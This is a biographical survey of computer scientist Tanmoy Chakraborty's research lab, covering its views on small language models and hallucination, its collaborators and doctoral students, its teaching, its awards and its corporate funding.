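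The best case for downscaling is that most uses of a language model are narrow and repetitive, and a small model that does one job well can run on a laptop or phone at little cost. Size alone is also a poor guide to quality. Goel and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model that beat a 280-billion-parameter one, using the same amount of computing, because it had more training data. In the abstract of a talk on small models, Chakraborty describes another approach, in which one component breaks a problem into parts so that a smaller model can solve them.

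Access is another argument for small models, particularly in India. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) describes a debate that began in June, when the US ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. An Indian university doesn't run the same risk of losing access to a model it can train and run itself. In *Paramanu*, a project that didn't involve Chakraborty, Niyogi, Gaussier and Bhattacharya trained models for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu from scratch on a single graphics processor. Projects like this suit languages that the largest multilingual models serve poorly.

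The position paper's judgement on scaling has not held up well, though. The strongest models of 2026 carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Small models are far less capable. Better training methods account for part of the progress, and because companies rarely publish the size of their models, outsiders can't say exactly how much is due to scale. But the models kept improving as the money and computing power behind them grew.

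Manindra Agrawal, the director of IIT Kanpur, told ThePrint that small models can't detect vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity system. This counts against the lab's choice of cyber-informatics as an application, although security also involves many simpler tasks. Goel and colleagues themselves accept that small models often struggle with complex language and with reasoning that has many parts. Chakraborty is more optimistic in his talk abstract, where he describes small models that "rival their larger counterparts".

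The cost of reaching a given level of ability has also fallen very quickly. This supports Chakraborty's view that models can match earlier top performance on a smaller budget. It also weakens the environmental argument against scaling, because the abilities gained by training an expensive frontier model soon become cheap for everyone, though total emissions can still rise if people use the models more.

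The main weakness of downscaling is that it still depends on large models. Distillation needs a capable teacher, and the proposed ensemble starts with a large model. *AI Scaling: From Up to Down and Out* (2025), another position paper, likewise describes scaling down as extracting the essential parts of large models. Downscaling is a sensible programme for a university lab, and probably a better use of its money than a bigger model. But it works best as a complement to scaling, and "enough of scaling" would be bad advice for the whole field.

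### Hallucination, creativity and facts

Chakraborty and Masud (2024) took a more exploratory approach in *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They ask whether hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, can sometimes be useful, and answer that it depends on the task. A list of capital cities is either right or wrong, which isn't true of a poem. Computer code falls in between, because a program can be inventive but still has to pass its tests.

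They also distinguish hallucination from randomness. Lowering a model's "temperature" makes its output more predictable, but if the model gives a wrong word the highest probability, it will repeat the mistake more consistently. They suggest that future interfaces could let users choose the balance between coherence and novelty.

The column's weak point is its definition of hallucination. Chakraborty and Masud describe it as producing content on which a model has had little or no training. By that standard, a correct solution to a new problem could count as a hallucination, while a falsehood copied from the training data might not. Later they count a picture in the wrong style as a hallucination because it doesn't follow a prompt to draw like Dürer. But a model can invent content, make a factual error or fail to follow a prompt without doing the other two. The column also proposes measuring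 creativity against a system that never hallucinates, but no such system exists.

Chakraborty was also the corresponding author of Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues' *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024. The paper continues the lab's interest in misinformation, with language models now a possible source of false content as well as a tool for detecting it. Because it has 18 authors, it is weaker evidence of his personal views than the column.

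In his COMPUTE keynote, Chakraborty applied similar concerns to teaching. Large language models have replaced many of the separate steps that NLP courses used to teach, such as designing features by hand. He argued that students should still learn the classical foundations alongside the new models, because they need those foundations to understand why the models work and where they fail.

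## Who has Chakraborty worked with and trained, and what recognition followed?

Shad Akhtar has been Chakraborty's closest colleague since the IIIT Delhi years, and the two kept working together after Chakraborty moved to IIT Delhi. In July 2024, almost two years after the move, the LCS2 home page still listed both as leaders of a "multi-institute research group".

The arrangement was practical, because many of the lab's doctoral students had enrolled at IIIT Delhi and finished their degrees there. Akhtar and Chakraborty jointly advised Aseem Srivastava, Megha Sundriyal and Karan Goyal, according to IIIT Delhi's list of doctoral students. Vikram Goyal, another professor there, co-supervised Sarah Masud and Yash Kumar Atri with Chakraborty. Akhtar also co-wrote most of Shivani Kumar's papers on emotion and sarcasm in conversation, although Chakraborty was her only official supervisor.

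### Collaborators outside the lab

Soumen Chakrabarti, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, co-wrote the 2024 study of chains of thought in Llama-2. His collaboration with Chakraborty began before the lab's work on reasoning. Webis' *Subhabrata Dutta* lists a 2022 paper by Dutta, Chakrabarti, Chakraborty and Samiya Caur on stance detection, which means working out whether a tweet's writer is for or against something. Their method needed few labelled tweets because it also used the network around them. Author lists don't show who contributed what, but Dutta was the first author of both papers, so he was probably the main link between the two professors.

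Chakraborty worked with clinicians on his counselling research. Vijay Krishnan, Swati Kedia and Koushik Sinha Deb, of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) hospitals, co-wrote the 2024 benchmark on summarising counselling sessions. Chakraborty explains why such summaries are difficult in *Transforming Mental Health Care with AI and Language Technology*, a lecture he offers through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. A counsellor or chatbot needs a record of earlier sessions when a client returns, and writing a good one takes specialist knowledge, since a fluent summary can still omit a remark that a psychiatrist would have recorded.

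The same lecture covers "dialogue acts", the purpose each utterance serves in a conversation, such as asking for information. Recognising them helps a program choose a better reply. Chakraborty argues for building these systems by pointing to the severe shortage of mental health professionals, especially in poorer countries. The shortage is a good reason to want help for counsellors, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can safely replace one.

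Chakraborty has held three visiting posts in Germany, at the Max Planck Institute (MPI) in Saarbrücken, TU Munich and TU Darmstadt, according to iSIGCSE. His students also have ties to these cities. Aditya Chetan, an undergraduate, got a place in the databases group at MPI for Informatics in 2019. Masud and Chakraborty wrote a 2024 paper, *Hate Personified*, with Viktor Hangya and Alexander Fraser, a professor at TU Munich, so the paper probably came about partly through Chakraborty's Munich connection. It tested whether a language model judges hate speech differently when the prompt mentions a place, asks the model to imitate a particular kind of person, or suggests an answer.

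### Six doctoral students

Hridoy Sankar Dutta began his doctorate in July 2017, two months after Chakraborty arrived at IIIT Delhi, and wrote his thesis on collusion. According to Dutta's CV, he joined the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre in February 2021, seven months before he finished the degree. The move was natural because services that trade retweets are a small black market. He worked there with Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, according to CySoc Lab's *Dr. Hridoy Sankar Dutta*. His work at Cambridge included a study of modified Android apps and the marketplaces that distribute them, according to the University of Cambridge. Since July 2024, he has been a lecturer in cyber security at the Gujarat campus of Australia's Deakin University.

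Subhabrata Dutta's path is harder to establish. Underline's *Subhabrata Dutta* describes him as a senior research associate at LCS2 in IIT Delhi, working on how language models reason. The LCS2 alumni list includes someone who wrote a thesis on online discussion, *Engagement to Persuasion*, and then took a postdoctoral post at TU Darmstadt. This was probably Dutta, who had published a paper on persuasion in online discussions with Chakraborty and Dipankar Das in 2020.

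Kumar (2024) stayed closer to her original subject. Her thesis, *Understanding and explaining affective traits in english and code-mixed conversations*, covers emotion, humour and sarcasm. One of its tasks is "emotion flip reasoning", in which a program has to find what in a conversation caused a speaker's emotion to change, for example from cheerful to angry. This is harder than labelling each sentence with an emotion, because the cause may be something another person said several turns earlier. Kumar and her colleagues also turned the problem into a shared task at SemEval 2024, part of a series of contests in language processing. She is now a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan, where she works with David Jurgens on culture and morality in language models (*Hi, I'm Shivani Kumar*).

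Yash Kumar Atri, whom IIIT Delhi's repository lists as Yash Kumar, wrote the thesis *Advancing text summarization with conscience, comprehension, and multimodality* (2024). "Multimodality" means using material such as video or sound as well as text. Atri defended the thesis on 14 June 2024 and joined Tom Hartvigsen at the University of Virginia the same month, according to Atri's homepage. Atri's research there is still about how language models generate text, with summarisation as one application.

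Masud (2025) made the rewriting of hateful posts part of a longer project in *Quantifying the Role of Contextual Signals for Modelling Hateful Text*. She argues that the words of a post are often not enough to show whether it is hateful, so programs should also use context, such as the social network around the post or background facts. Across five pairs of datasets and models, she found that context helped both simple statistical classifiers and large language models. She also warns that some of these signals have toxic connotations and that others are hard to use at scale. Two chapters deal with implicit hatred, which the rewriting system had mostly left out.

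Masud credits Chakraborty with introducing her to social computing and helping her win both her doctoral fellowships. Wipro supported the first from 2020 to 2023, and the second came from Google. She is now a postdoc at the University of Copenhagen, studying stereotypes and narratives, according to PyCon DE's *Sarah Masud*.

Aseem Srivastava worked on the counselling project. *Towards enhanced conversational dynamics for effective virtual therapist-assistive counseling* (Srivastava, 2025) covers understanding what the client says in a session, summarising it, generating replies and judging whether the client trusts the system. He says specialists were closely involved at every stage.

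The thesis abstract is not quite consistent about the software's purpose. It first presents virtual assistants as an "alternative" to scarce human support and later says they should make professionals more efficient. In his lecture, Chakraborty leans towards the first view, describing a system that gives users an "end-to-end counseling experience". The two aims need different evidence, because a therapist can catch mistakes in notes that a tool drafts, but nobody is there to catch a chatbot's mistakes when it is alone with a distressed person. Srivastava has since become a postdoctoral researcher at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, according to AcademicJobs' *MBZUAI Google Award*.

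If the Darmstadt entry is Dutta's, all six took research posts abroad, and Hridoy Dutta has since returned to India. The six are among the lab's best-documented students, so their careers aren't a fair sample of everyone who trained there.

### Undergraduates as first authors

Two of the lab's main papers from 2019 had undergraduates as first authors. Dattatreya Mohapatra, who graduated that year, led the study of citation trees, which won the best student paper award at the Joint Conference on Digital Libraries. Chetan led the CoReRank study of retweet trading, with fellow undergraduate Brihi Joshi as second author. In 2021 the Indian National Academy of Engineering gave the pair an award for their undergraduate thesis. According to LCS2, Joshi had earlier won one of eight Snap research scholarships given worldwide, which came with an internship.

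Other students published on problems close to the lab's existing work. Sarthika Dhawan's study of collusion on shopping sites won the award for best computer science B.Tech thesis at IIIT Delhi in 2019, and she presented a paper at IJCAI, a major AI conference, that summer. Joykirat Singh, who won the institute's silver medal as the best B.Tech student of 2023, was second author of the chain-of-thought study. The ACL Anthology also lists him as first author of a 2025 paper with Subhabrata Dutta and Chakraborty on changing a language model's behaviour with little data.

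### Teaching

IIIT Delhi gave Chakraborty teaching awards for both terms of his first academic year teaching there, 2017–18. It gave him another in 2019 for his courses on natural language processing and information retrieval (the study of search), and one more in 2020.

He also teaches Social Network Analysis on NPTEL, a free online platform run by Indian universities. Shivani Kumar was a teaching assistant for the course from 2022 to 2024. His two textbooks, *Social Network Analysis* and *Introduction to Large Language Models*, cover the subject he started with and the one he works on now.

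This record probably explains his 2025 award for Outstanding Contribution to Computing Education from ACM India. When ACM India (2023) gave the same award to Sudip Misra of IIT Kharagpur, it cited his online courses and textbooks. That year's award came with 700,000 rupees from Microsoft Research India. The programme for COMPUTE, where Chakraborty gave his keynote on teaching, describes him as the 2025 winner.

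In July 2024, Chakraborty also took part in a discussion of ChatGPT and plagiarism on DD Urdu, an Indian state television channel.

### Fellowships and prizes

The table draws mainly on the news pages of LCS2 and on biographies from Underline and iSIGCSE.

| Date | Honour | Who grants it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | Ramanujan Fellowship | Science and Engineering Research Board, an Indian government body | Helping researchers return to India from abroad |
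| About 2018 | DAAD visiting professorship, MPI Saarbrücken | German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) | Academic visit |
| December 2019 | ASEM-DUO faculty fellowship | ASEM-DUO, an intergovernmental programme | Exchanges between Asia and Europe |
| May 2022 | PAKDD Early Career Research Award | Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining | Early-career research in data mining |
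| October 2022 | PECFAR fellowship, TU Munich | Indo-German Science and Technology Centre | Applied research with a German partner |
| February 2023 | Young Engineers Award for 2021–22 | Institution of Engineers (India) | Work in computer engineering |
| April 2023 | Distinguished Speaker, 2023–2025 | ACM | Giving lectures to outside audiences |
| By November 2025 | Humboldt visiting professorship, TU Darmstadt | Alexander von Humboldt Foundation | Academic visit |
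| 2025 | Young Associate | Indian National Science Academy (INSA) | Research in language processing and computational social science |
| 2025 | Outstanding Contribution to Computing Education | ACM India | Teaching computing in India |

The Saarbrücken date is approximate. IIIT Delhi's profile, which probably dates from about 2018, mentions a DAAD faculty award, most likely for that visit. LCS2 announced an "Early Career Research Award" in May 2018, four years before the PAKDD prize with almost the same name.

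The German fellowships paid for visits, and the ACM post is an invitation to lecture. The PAKDD and INSA awards are closer to judgements of his research.

The citation from INSA (2025) lists several projects: SpotFake, which detects fake news from text and images together; SAFE-MEME, which detects hate speech in memes; MenstLLaMA, a language model for menstrual health education in India; and research on Hinglish. It doesn't mention permanence or his other work on network communities. It also credits Chakraborty personally with developing SpotFake, although the first author was Shivangi Singhal, a doctoral student he was then supervising with Rajiv Ratn Shah. Citations for individual awards often credit the recipient this way, but the lab's research has been a group effort.

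Two prizes went to papers rather than to Chakraborty alone. The outstanding paper award at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing, probably went to Eshaan Tanwar's first-author study of how multilingual models can use examples in one language to do a task in another. The AI for Social Good award at IJCAI 2023 probably went to research led by Atharva Kulkarni on estimating poverty in rural India. Both matches are inferred from the papers LCS2 announced for the two conferences.

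### Money from companies

Companies often call a research grant a "faculty award", which makes it sound like a prize. LCS2's news pages record the following:

- **Google:** a faculty award in data mining (September 2018), another for TensorFlow 2.0, its machine-learning software (November 2021), and an exploreCS award shared with Akhtar and Vinayak Abrol (December 2021)
- **Egregore Labs,** a financial technology start-up: an unrestricted award (July 2018)
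- **IBM:** an unrestricted grant to strengthen ties between IIIT Delhi and IBM Research (September 2019)
- **LinkedIn:** a grant for research on misinformation (May 2021)
- **JP Morgan:** a faculty award (August 2023)
- **Adobe:** a faculty award (September 2023)

iSIGCSE also mentions a faculty award from Microsoft. Facebook gave the lab something different in August 2020: access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on social media.

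Some of these companies run the kinds of platforms that the lab studies, and a researcher who depends on a platform for money or data has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. There is at least one sign that Google's funding didn't deter Chakraborty. The company had been funding him since 2018, and he and Hridoy Dutta later published research on the black market for engagement on YouTube, which Google owns.
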